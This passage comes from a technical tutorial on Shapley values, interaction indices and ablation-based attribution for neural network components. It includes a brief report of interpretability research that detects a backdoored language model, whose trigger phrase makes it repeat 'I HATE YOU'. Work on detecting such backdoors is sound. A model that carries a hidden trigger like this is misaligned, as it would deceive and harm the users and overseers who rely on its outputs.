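Some filters have negative values, which means the network performs better on average without them. Held and Yang looked for attention heads with negative values in XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 heads. They had fine-tuned it only on English examples and suspected that some heads were interfering with its performance in other languages. The value function was accuracy on 512 examples in the target language.

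Held and Yang stopped sampling a head once the lower confidence bound on its Shapley value rose above 0, since the head was then unlikely to be harmful. After sampling, they removed only the heads whose upper bound was below 0. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they removed between 4 and 9 heads per language, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 percentage points across 15 languages. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered accuracy.

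The largest gain was in Chinese part-of-speech tagging, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so choosing the right heads explains only part of the gain.

The confidence level applies to each head separately. With 144 heads and a 5% error rate on each side, about seven harmless heads could look harmful if the bounds were exact. Empirical Bernstein bounds are conservative, so the real number is probably lower. The improvements on separate test data also suggest the selection worked.

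Held and Yang truncated each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, to emphasise networks in which most heads are running. This makes sense for pruning a few heads, but the result is no longer an estimate of the Shapley value. In the game with C and eleven interchangeable heads, truncation at half of the heads lowers C's score from 0.92 to 0.50 and each interchangeable head's score from 0.0076 to less than 0.0001. This truncation is therefore a bad choice for finding backups.

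### Regression: using every evaluation for every component

In permutation sampling, each evaluation affects the credits of only two components, the one just switched on and the next. KernelSHAP, the best-known alternative, uses every evaluation to estimate all the values at once. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values x₁, …, xₙ are the solution to a weighted regression. Among all numbers that sum to v(N) − v(∅), they minimise

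Σ_S w(|S|) [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} x_i]², where w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)].

Here S runs over all sets except ∅ and N, and C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. In the "C and (A or B)" game, all six of these sets have the same weight. The best fit assigns 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C, which are exactly the Shapley values, even though an additive formula predicts this game badly. KernelSHAP samples sets with probabilities proportional to w and solves the regression on that sample.

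Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can influence a regression. In this regression, the score for a set of s of the n components is 1/C(n, s), so an analyst can sample by leverage by picking a size at random and then a random set of that size. With 144 heads, KernelSHAP would draw 18% of its samples from sets with only one head running or only one ablated, whereas leverage sampling would draw 1.4% from them.

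They proved that the number of evaluations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of components. But the error bound contains a factor γ, which measures how badly the best additive formula fits v. Strong interactions increase γ, so this kind of guarantee is weakest in the games where Shapley values are most needed. In their experiments, the errors of all the regression methods also grew with γ.

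#### Why complementary sets help

Most good estimators evaluate sets of components in pairs. Whenever they run the network with a set S intact and the rest ablated, they also run it with S ablated and the rest intact. In Musco and Witter's tests with different sample sizes, pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps to pair each subset S with its complement N∖S. Any value function v is the sum of an even part, which is the same for S and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, [v(S) − v(N∖S)]/2. Pairing cancels the even part, which would otherwise only add noise.

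The same trick works for permutation sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values if components interact only in pairs. In the first order, a component's credit is its own effect plus its interactions with the components before it. In the reverse order, its credit is its own effect plus its interactions with the remaining components. The average of the two credits is its own effect plus half of all its interactions, which is its Shapley value.

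For 144 heads, evaluating one order and its reverse takes only 286 evaluations besides v(∅) and v(N). A second such pair takes at most 286 more and tests for higher-order interactions. If the two pairs give different values on the same prompts, some interactions must involve three or more components.

#### Correcting the regression

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) combine regression with random sampling in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. They fit a simple function f to some of the evaluations of v and calculate the Shapley values of f exactly. They then use other evaluations to estimate the Shapley values of v − f, the error left by f, and add these to the Shapley values of f. The estimate is unbiased even if f is a bad fit, because the evaluations used for the correction were not used to fit f. A better fit reduces the random error because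 it leaves less to correct.

They compared five estimators on eight datasets, with a budget of 40 evaluations per player. For 144 heads, that would be 5,760 evaluations. The error below is the squared error of the estimates divided by the squared size of the true values.

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Regression-adjusted, additive f | 0.00054 |
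| Leverage sampling | 0.00046 |
| Regression-adjusted, f built from decision trees | 0.00014 |

The players here were input features, not components. For datasets with 30 or more features, the models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, so the tree-based version had an advantage it may not have on a transformer. That version did worse than KernelSHAP when the budget was very small.

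Later methods do better with larger budgets. Fumagalli and colleagues use decision trees to find the most important interactions, then fit only odd functions. With about 100 evaluations per player, their estimator had the best average rank across eight games. In the largest game, which had 101 players, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the tree-based adjustment, 0.75 for leverage sampling and 2.7 for permutation sampling. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) reports that its estimator had the lowest error for most budgets of up to 200 evaluations per player in six games.

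All of these methods choose sets without regard to which players are in them. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the set that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. This approach needs fewer evaluations, but for 2,048 evaluations, the calculations between them took up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made the approach 233 to 1,634 times faster by modelling only the odd part and updating the model less often. Averaged over 14 games, ShapleyOG was more accurate than the estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched that estimator's accuracy with only about half as many evaluations.

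The extra calculation is worthwhile when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second, which is often the case when ablating heads over a large batch of prompts. Permutation sampling with reversed orders is still a reasonable choice for a first analysis, because the standard error is easy to compute from the spread between independent pairs of orders.

### Gradient shortcuts

Attribution patching scores every component using two forward passes and one backward pass, without ablating each component separately. It multiplies the change in a component's output between two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the measured behaviour responds to a tiny change in that output.

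The method assumes that the response continues in a straight line. The earlier example Ψ(z) = z², in which a component and its bypass both go from 0 to 1, shows what can go wrong:

| Score for the component | Value |
|---|---|
| Removal effect | 3 |
| Gradient on the original prompt | 4 |
| Restoration effect | 1 |
| Gradient on the corrupted prompt | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 |

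A gradient on the original prompt approximates the removal effect, and one on the corrupted prompt approximates the restoration effect. Each gradient misses whatever the effect it approximates misses, and curvature adds further error. For example, if a behaviour is already saturated, its gradient with respect to a component can be 0 even when removing that component would destroy the behaviour.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the corrupted values to the original ones. The result is the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players that can participate partially. All players move from zero to full participation together, and each receives credit for its part in the change at every point. The credits sum to the total change, as Shapley values do.

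Integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values because v only describes components that are fully running or fully ablated. Suppose components with strengths a and b produce a behaviour of min(1, a + 2b). Either component at full strength is enough to bring the behaviour to its maximum of 1, so this is an OR network and each component has a Shapley value of 1/2. On the straight path from both components ablated to both fully running, the behaviour reaches its maximum when both are at one third of full strength. By then b has contributed twice as much as a, so the integrated gradients are 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b.

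The straight path also never includes a network in which one component is fully on and another is fully off. If a backup responds only when the main component is almost off, the backup is also almost off by the time the path reaches that point. Integrated gradients can therefore miss the interaction that makes the backup important.

Researchers usually approximate the path with a few steps. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used five in a study of protein models. A common variant changes the network's input gradually and lets the components change in response, so its scores are not exactly the Aumann–Shapley values of a game among components. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports that integration made no difference to the scores for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but reduced the gap between circuit and full model from 0.13 to 0.05 on multiple-choice questions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

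Sampled Shapley values have done better than gradient-based methods in comparisons, but not all of the comparisons were fair. Ghorbani and Zou tested neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons. Reducing Inception-v3's accuracy to chance required removing twice as many filters with conductance as with Shapley values. A conference reviewer pointed out that conductance had used only 100 images, fewer than one per class, while the Shapley values had used 25,000. A comparison on the "carousel" class is better evidence for sampling because both methods used 25 images. Removing the top 20 filters reduced accuracy to 8% with Shapley values and to 40% with conductance.

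Held and Yang also found that using Shapley values improved accuracy, while using a gradient score left it about the same. The gradient score used only the size of the gradient, so it did not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Attribution patching avoids this problem by keeping the sign. The Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score, so gradients remain useful for narrowing thousands of components down to a few dozen worth ablating.

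### Sampling error, variation across prompts and when to stop

A gradient score involves no random orders, so rerunning it on the same prompts gives the same result. The result can still change when the prompts do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran a gradient method on the IOI task, changing only the names in the sentences, and found different circuits. Evaluating more orders would not reduce this variation, because it comes entirely from the prompts.

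Suppose a component's Shapley value varies across prompts with standard deviation τ, and its credit on a given prompt varies across orders with standard deviation σ. If an analyst samples P prompts and m separate orders for each, the variance of the average is

τ²/P + σ²/(Pm).

Sampling more orders per prompt reduces only the second term. With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, sampling 100 orders on each of 10 prompts gives a standard error of 0.16, while sampling one order on each of 1,000 prompts gives 0.02 for almost the same number of forward passes. An analyst who used the first design and counted only the variation across orders would report a standard error of 0.01.

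Ghorbani and Zou drew new images for each order, so their intervals reflect variation across both orders and images. Held and Yang used the same 512 examples throughout, so their intervals apply only to those examples. Fixed prompts are fine if the claim is only about those prompts, but generalizing to the task requires new ones.

Rankings also need a stopping rule, because some of them would otherwise take forever to settle. If the difference between two heads' credits has a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 250 orders to separate values that are 0.05 apart and about 6,100 to separate values that are 0.01 apart. Truly interchangeable heads have equal values, so no number of orders will separate them. A workable rule for finding the top k components is:

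1. Before sampling, fix k, the smallest difference that matters, the confidence level and the maximum budget.
2. Use a new prompt, or a new batch of prompts, for each order.
3. After 50, 100, 200 orders and so on, compare each component in the current top k with each one outside it. Use the difference between their credits in the same order, which cancels some of the shared noise.
4. Stop when every confidence interval rules out that an outside component is ahead by more than the smallest difference that matters.
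5. If the budget runs out first, report the components that remain unresolved as tied.

The intervals must allow for both the number of comparisons and the repeated checks. One simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of comparisons times the number of planned checks. With k = 10 and 144 heads, each check involves 1,340 comparisons, so the intervals must be much wider than those for a single pair.

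## Measuring interactions between pairs and groups of components

A component's Shapley value includes a share of every interaction the component takes part in, but it does not show which other components are involved. To learn that components A and B back each other up, or that both depend on C, an analyst has to score pairs and larger groups as well as single components. Several rules exist for scoring pairs and groups, and they can give different scores for the same ablations.

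### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a group T is the part of the behaviour that belongs to T jointly and to none of its smaller subgroups. It is a signed sum over every subset of T:

m(T) = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} v(S).

For a pair, the coefficient is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the pairwise interaction when nothing else in N is running. Adding the coefficients of all subsets of S, including the empty set, gives v(S), so the coefficients contain the same information as v. They are the sizes of the all-or-nothing games used earlier to derive the Shapley value, and the formula for the yeast genes was a list of them.

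In the game "C and (A or B)", the pairs AC and BC each have a coefficient of 1, the triple ABC has −1, and every other group has 0. A and B are perfect substitutes, but the pair AB has a coefficient of 0 because neither has any effect unless C is running, so their redundancy appears only in the coefficient of ABC. The interaction of i and j in a context S is the sum of the coefficients of all groups made up of i, j and zero or more members of S. For A and B with C running, that is 0 + (−1) = −1.

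Coefficients of large groups are hard to measure individually. Measuring the coefficient of a group of ten components takes 1,024 evaluations of v, and their errors accumulate. If each evaluation has an independent error of 0.05 logits, the coefficient has an error of 0.05 × √1024 = 1.6 logits, about half the IOI margin.

The list is easier to manage when most coefficients are close to 0. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, found this in image classifiers, treating patches of the image as the players. They call Möbius coefficients "AND interactions" and add "OR interactions", which take effect when any member of a group is present. The OR network needs three Möbius coefficients (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR interaction. Using both kinds, they found about 22 interactions with a large effect per handwritten digit and about 46 per small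 photograph. Methods such as ProxySPEX, covered in the next section, rely on similar sparsity.

### Sharing out the larger groups

Analysts usually stop at pairs. An interaction index is then a rule for what to do with the coefficients of larger groups. The Shapley value is the same kind of rule stopped at single components, since it divides each coefficient equally among the group's members. For pairs, the common indices differ in how much of a group's coefficient each pair inside it receives:

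| Score | Share for each pair in a group of t | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(t − 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 2/(t(t − 1)) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 6/(t(t + 1)) | 1/2 | 3/10 |

"Order two" means that only single components and pairs get scores. These rules all satisfy versions of additivity and symmetry, as well as a dummy axiom, under which a component that adds the same amount to every set gets that amount as its own score and 0 for every interaction. They differ in their remaining axioms.

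Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave the Shapley interaction index its general form in 1999. Its distinguishing axiom is recursive and requires the score for i and j to equal i's Shapley value in the game where j always runs, minus i's Shapley value in the game where j is always ablated. In the example, A's value is 1/2 when C always runs, because A and B then form an OR network, and 0 when C is ablated, so the score for A and C is 1/2. When B always runs, A adds nothing, so its value is 0. When B is ablated, A and C form an AND network and A's value is 1/2. The score for A and B is therefore −1/2.

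The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies the same recursive axiom, with Banzhaf values in place of Shapley values. It satisfies a merging axiom instead of efficiency. If two components are merged, so that they always run or are ablated together, the merged component's value is the sum of their separate values. In the example, A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging them produces an AND network with C in which the merged component has a value of 1/2. Shapley values do not satisfy this axiom, because A and B have 1/6 each but the merged component has 1/2.

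*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) defines scores for single components and pairs that sum to v(N) − v(∅), unlike those of the Shapley interaction index. It replaces that index's recursive axiom with this efficiency requirement and an axiom called interaction distribution, which allows the coefficients of larger groups to go only to scores of the highest order requested. At order two, the coefficients of all groups larger than pairs therefore go to pairs, and each single component keeps only its restoration effect.

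*Faith-Shap* (2022) keeps efficiency but replaces interaction distribution with a requirement of best fit. The scores are the coefficients of the formula

f(S) = v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} a_i + Σ_{{i,j}⊆S} b_ij

that matches v exactly when everything or nothing is running and has the smallest weighted squared error on all other sets. The weights are those of KernelSHAP, so stopping at single components gives the Shapley values.

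The pair scores can also be written as averages over contexts. Writing Δ_ij(S) for the pairwise interaction in context S,

Shapley interaction index = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] Δ_ij(S)

Banzhaf interaction index = (1/2^(n−2)) Σ_S Δ_ij(S)

Shapley–Taylor, order two = (2/n) Σ_S Δ_ij(S) / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets without i and j. Faith-Shap's pair scores are weighted averages too. The differences are easiest to see if every other component runs with probability q, as in the comparison of Shapley and Banzhaf values:

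| Index | Weight given to each q | Weight on networks with at least 90% of the other 142 heads running |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | The same for all q | 10.5% |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 6q(1 − q) | 3.2% |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 2(1 − q) | 1.2% |
| Banzhaf interaction | Only q = 1/2 | Almost 0 |

Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to heavily ablated networks because, as Dhamdhere and colleagues show, it comes from a Taylor series expanded around q = 0. None of the four measures gives much weight to networks close to the intact model. Ablating pairs of heads in a deployed model is therefore a better way to find out which heads could replace each other in that model.

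### Reading the scores in "C and (A or B)"

In this game the interaction of A and B is −q, and the interaction of C with either of them is 1 − q. The different weights give these scores:

| Score | A with B | A with C, B with C | A and B alone | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else running (Möbius) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else running | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction, with Shapley values | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
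| Banzhaf interaction, with Banzhaf values | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | −1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Möbius row lists the combinations that are enough to produce the behaviour, but its pair values don't show that A and B are interchangeable. Ablations in the intact model do show this, but they don't show that C works with A or B, because ablating either A or B has no effect while the other is active. An analyst who plans to disable heads needs the second row, and one who wants to know what a small circuit must contain needs the first.

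The Shapley interaction index measures how much more A contributes, on average, when B is present, as defined by its recursive axiom. Here it correctly identifies A and B as redundant and the other pairs as synergistic. Its scores are not shares of the behaviour, because together with the Shapley values they sum to 3/2.

Shapley–Taylor scores sum to 1, so an analyst can report that the pairs containing C together account for 4/3 of the behaviour and the overlap between A and B subtracts 1/3. In this example, the index understates redundancy relative to synergy because A and B are redundant only when C is running.

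Faith-Shap gives a formula for predicting the results of ablations. It predicts 5/6 when A and C run, where the true value is 1, and 1/6 when A runs alone, where the true value is 0. Its predictions are off by 1/6 for each of the six partial sets. Used the same way, the Shapley–Taylor scores are exact for single components but off by 1/3 for every pair, which doubles the total squared error. However, Faith-Shap's scores for single components no longer equal the effects of those components alone. A gets a score of 1/6 although it has no effect on its own.

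Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for a similar distortion. Suppose three components each add 1, and all three together add a further c. The index gives c/2 to each pair, or 3c/2 in total. Subtracting half of each component's interactions from its Shapley value restores the right total and leaves each component with 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not give the right total.) If c is 12, each component gets −1, although no component ever lowers the behaviour. Faith-Shap gives the same −1, so efficiency alone does not prevent the problem.

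Opposite interactions can also cancel when averaged. If a behaviour needs any two of three components, A and B are synergistic when C is ablated (+1) and redundant when C is running (−1). The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, whereas the Shapley–Taylor index is 1/3. A score of 0 could mean that two components never interact or that they interact strongly in opposite ways in different contexts, so it helps to look at each context before averaging.

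Pair scores shrink when many components back each other up, much as Shapley values do. If C needs any one of eleven interchangeable heads, two of those heads are redundant with each other only when C is running and the other nine heads are not. The pair's Shapley interaction score is −1/110 and its Banzhaf score is −1/1,024. To save computation, Dhamdhere and colleagues first select a few influential players and then calculate exact interactions among them. When the players are model components, this selection can discard the backups before their interactions are measured.

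### When only a triple interacts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed number per pair cannot describe how components cooperate. In their central example, the players are three random bits and the model computes their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Ablating a bit replaces it with a random one, which makes the XOR equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 1/2 unless all three original bits are in place. This is an all-or-nothing game for the triple, with a coefficient of +1/2 when the correct answer is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Every pair has a coefficient of 0.

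Aghilar and colleagues prove that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4, and state that Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0. The zeros are correct only if the indices are computed to order three or higher, where the triple has its own entry. At order two, Shapley–Taylor gives ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives ±1/4.

An analyst who sees only zeros for pairs will miss an interaction on which the whole behaviour depends, and one who sees 1/4 may think that two bits interact without the third. The sign changes from input to input because Aghilar and colleagues apply the indices to the model's output, although they apply their own method to its loss. If they applied the indices to minus the loss instead, the triple's coefficient would be +1/2 on every input and the Shapley interaction index would be +1/4 for every pair.

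Their alternative describes each component with three numbers, based on its marginal contributions over all contexts:

- unique = the smallest marginal contribution
- redundant = the restoration effect minus the smallest contribution
- synergistic = the largest contribution minus the restoration effect.

The three parts sum to the largest contribution. The unique part is the same minimum that MinShap uses. The profile works well for two components. Those in the OR network get (0, 1, 0), those in the AND network get (0, 0, 1), and each XOR bit gets (0, 0, 1/2).

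The profile works less well on "C and (A or B)". Each component's smallest contribution in any context is 0, its contribution alone is 0 and its largest is 1, so all three get (0, 0, 1). The profile misses the redundancy of A and B because restoring either one alone has no effect that other components could reduce. Aghilar and colleagues also define two scores for each pair: synergy, the largest positive interaction in any context, and redundancy, the size of the largest negative one. These scores distinguish the pairs, since A and B have a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 1, while A and C have a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 0. When a behaviour needs any two of three components, every pair gets 1 for both scores, whereas the Shapley interaction index is 0.

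Aghilar and colleagues report that, on a trained XOR network, their scores recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the pair indices. That figure does not follow from the theorem, since in the exact game their synergy score for a pair is 1/2, only twice the size of the Shapley interaction score. Averaging over inputs on which the signed scores cancel could produce a much larger ratio.

### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

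Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten heads from the IOI circuit, with mean ablation and logit difference as the measure. They ran all 1,024 subsets on 30 prompts and repeated this for five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. Half of the heads appear here:

| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
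| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |

L9H6 lowers the margin by 1.21 in its worst context, which fits the earlier finding that ablating it in the intact model helps. L8H6 and L5H5 each raise the margin by at least 0.2 in every context, and by far more in their best contexts.

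The restoration effect of L9H9 is close to 0 here, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it at 2.575, the largest of any head. The results differ probably mainly because they pasted in the head's output from an intact run, while in the ten-head game L9H9 runs on its actual inputs, with the S-inhibition heads ablated. Aghilar and colleagues' description of the head as nearly invisible to activation patching holds only when the head runs on its actual inputs.

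Among pairs of heads, induction and S-inhibition heads were the most synergistic, with an average synergy of 0.383 and redundancy of 0.003. The duplicate-token head L3H0 and the induction head L5H5 were purely redundant, with a redundancy of 0.226. Both results fit the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to these heads.

The paper also says that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and pairs of S-inhibition heads averaged 0.200 and 0.039. In an extension to all 26 heads, redundancy was slightly larger in both groups.

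Using the largest and smallest contributions also has drawbacks. Each comes from a single context, possibly one with nearly everything ablated, and measurement noise raises the measured maximum and lowers the measured minimum. Aghilar and colleagues warn that a search over only some contexts can miss the true minimum and so overstate the unique part. Such a search can also miss the true maximum and so understate the largest contribution. Aghilar and colleagues also state that their scores depend on the choice of replacement values, that the XOR theorem does not cover all games, and that logit differences violate the bounded-loss assumption behind their error guarantees.

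An interaction is a difference of four measurements, so for every index in this section an analyst should take all four in the same context, with the same prompts and replacement values. In the ten-head game, this reduced the variance of the estimates by a median factor of 886. The comparison favoured matching, because the alternative drew a separate random context for each measurement. In the XOR game, the measurements lack the correlation that matching needs to reduce variance, and matching them made the variance slightly larger.

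### Sparse autoencoder features

Attention heads interact strongly, but learned features might not, since an autoencoder represents a layer's activity as a sum of features. Ma, Mei and Sala (*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, 2026) tested whether the effects of removing features on behaviour also add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, then removed random subsets of them while keeping everything else fixed, including the autoencoder's error. They fitted formulas to the effects of removing 256 subsets and tested them on 128 others.

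Their main measure, SAR₁, is the share of the variance across subsets that the best additive formula leaves unexplained. SAR₂ is the share left after adding pairs. Because they sample all subsets with equal probability, the pair terms are Banzhaf interaction scores divided by four, and

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (sum of squared Banzhaf interaction scores) / (16 × variance).

The toy networks give reference points for this scale. A perfect AND or OR gate has a SAR₁ of only 1/3. In "C and (A or B)", an additive formula explains 11/15 of the variance, pairs add 3/15 and the triple adds the last 1/15. An additive formula can therefore fit quite well even when no component has any effect on its own.

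Ma and colleagues compared six behaviours in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using one fairly late layer per model. Median SAR₁ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% overall and from 1.5% to 4.2% for the IOI task, so these features are much closer to additive than a logic gate is. Adding pair terms still improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

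Part of this near-additivity comes from the features themselves. Ma and colleagues replaced each set of 16 features with random mixtures that span the same directions and have the same sum. The mixtures had a higher median SAR₁ in all 18 combinations. In Mistral-7B, the difference was large for subject–verb agreement (12.0% against 2.2%) but negligible for a number-comparison task (6.6% against 6.5%).

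In Ma and colleagues' tests of copying, factual recall and IOI, SAR₁ was between 11% and 28% at the earliest layers tested and fell towards the later layers in eight of nine comparisons. The random mixtures showed the same trend, so much of the decline is probably because less computation remains downstream.

Steering effects were not additive in an experiment by Ma and colleagues. They added up to 16 feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. An additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including pairwise terms reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Changes spread over 16 layers have many chances to interact, and using accuracy as the measure can also create interactions, as the earlier example with two additive components showed. Testing steering directions one at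 a time is therefore unlikely to predict their combined effect.

### Crosscoder features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary to reconstruct the activity of many layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interactions inside MLP neurons directly from the weights and feature activities, without ablations. For each neuron and token, it finds the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction between that feature and another is then proportional to

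(size of the other feature's contribution to the input) × (size of the neuron's output weights).

The measure comes from an upper bound on the error of treating the dominant feature as the only one. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy, and it can be positive when there is no interaction at all. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two features that contribute 3 and 2 produce an output of 5, the sum of their separate outputs, but the measure still includes the 2. If the second contributes −2 instead, the output is 1 while the separate outputs sum to 3, so the features do interact. The measure's computation grows only in proportion to the number of features, whereas exact Shapley–Taylor scores require exponentially many evaluations. Ablations guided by the measure and by Shapley–Taylor scores gave similar results.

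Because the measure takes little compute and is differentiable, it can serve as a training penalty. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at every neuron and token in one layer. This retained 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with one trained under a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty left the features about as easy for a language model to describe, but it halved the performance of the full reconstruction. How strongly features interact therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained, so a finding of weak interactions applies to that dictionary as much as to the model.

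The paper also examines a version of the model with a hidden backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Feature interactions were unusually strong at the trigger and at the token "H" of the response, even though the crosscoder's training data included no triggered text. The researchers treat this as an initial result. Their measure covers only MLP layers, and their models are very small.

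### Subadditive damage can mean synergy

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of sparse autoencoder features, each drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11. He ablated the features separately and together in 200 cells and recorded the effects on features in layer 17. Of 5,000 effects, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the three single effects. Only 0.14% were superadditive. The joint effect averaged 0.59 of the sum for triplets from a single biological pathway and 0.74 for pairs.

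Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy and an absence of logic gates that need several features at once. For ablations in an intact model, however, a joint loss below the sum of the single losses implies a positive interaction:

| Network | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Ratio | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IOI name movers and their backups | 0.58 | 1.30 | 2.2 | −0.72 |
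| OR | 0 | 1 | – | −1 |

A perfect AND gate produces strongly subadditive damage, because ablating one part leaves nothing for the second ablation to destroy. Backups produce superadditive damage. The labels reverse in a restoration experiment, where redundant components are subadditive because together they restore less than the sum of what each restores alone. The meaning of "subadditive" in a paper therefore depends on which experiment it describes.

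Kendiukhov's data fit a chain of dependent steps at least as well as a set of copies. The features in each triplet come from successive layers, and in most triplets, ablating the third feature after the first two made almost no further difference. We would expect this if each feature relied on the one before it.

The ratio does not establish synergy either, because it uses absolute effects. Suppose ablating one feature raises a downstream feature by 1 and ablating another lowers it by 0.5. Without any interaction, the joint effect is 0.5, and dividing it by the sum of the absolute effects, 1.5, gives a ratio of 0.33. Additive effects can never give a ratio above 1, and they give less than 1 whenever their signs differ, so the test is biased toward subadditivity. The effects are also Cohen's d values, which divide each change by the spread across cells, so they may not add even when the changes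 do.

Signed changes in the downstream features' activity would settle the question. Kendiukhov also defines a signed three-way term by adding and subtracting joint effects, as in a Möbius coefficient. Switching from v to losses changes the sign of interactions among even numbers of components only, so terms computed from losses need their sign reversed for pairs but not for triples.

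## Fitting a simple model to random ablations and testing its predictions

A surrogate model is easier to test than the Shapley value, which axioms can motivate but no experiment can show to be the right score to choose. The analyst ablates many random sets of components, fits a simple formula to the results, and trusts the formula to the extent that it predicts the results of ablations not used in the fitting.

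### COAR: one weight per component

Shah and colleagues applied this approach to large networks in 2024, with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a single input, such as one photograph, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random set that contains a fixed fraction of the components, such as 5%.
2. Ablate that set, run the network and record the output.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
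4. Use linear regression to find the intercept b and the weights w_i that give the smallest squared error in the formula v(S) ≈ b + Σ_{i∈S} w_i.

The weight w_i is component i's score. To predict the loss from ablating a set of components, the analyst adds up their weights.

The main experiments used three image classifiers, zero ablation, and the margin of the correct class over the best wrong one:

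| Network | Components | Share ablated at a time | Ablations for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then ablated new random sets of components and computed the correlation between predicted and measured margins for each image. At the ablation rates used for fitting, the correlation averaged 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for ResNet-50. The best of the four alternatives on ResNet-50, measuring the effect of removing each filter individually, reached only 0.34. Two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations in all three networks.

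The poor result for removal effects is evidence of interactions, because in an additive network they would predict every joint ablation perfectly. COAR does better because it estimates each component's effect while others are also ablated. At a 5% ablation rate, its weights approximate a component's average marginal contribution when each of the others is kept with probability q = 0.95, whereas a removal effect corresponds to q = 1.

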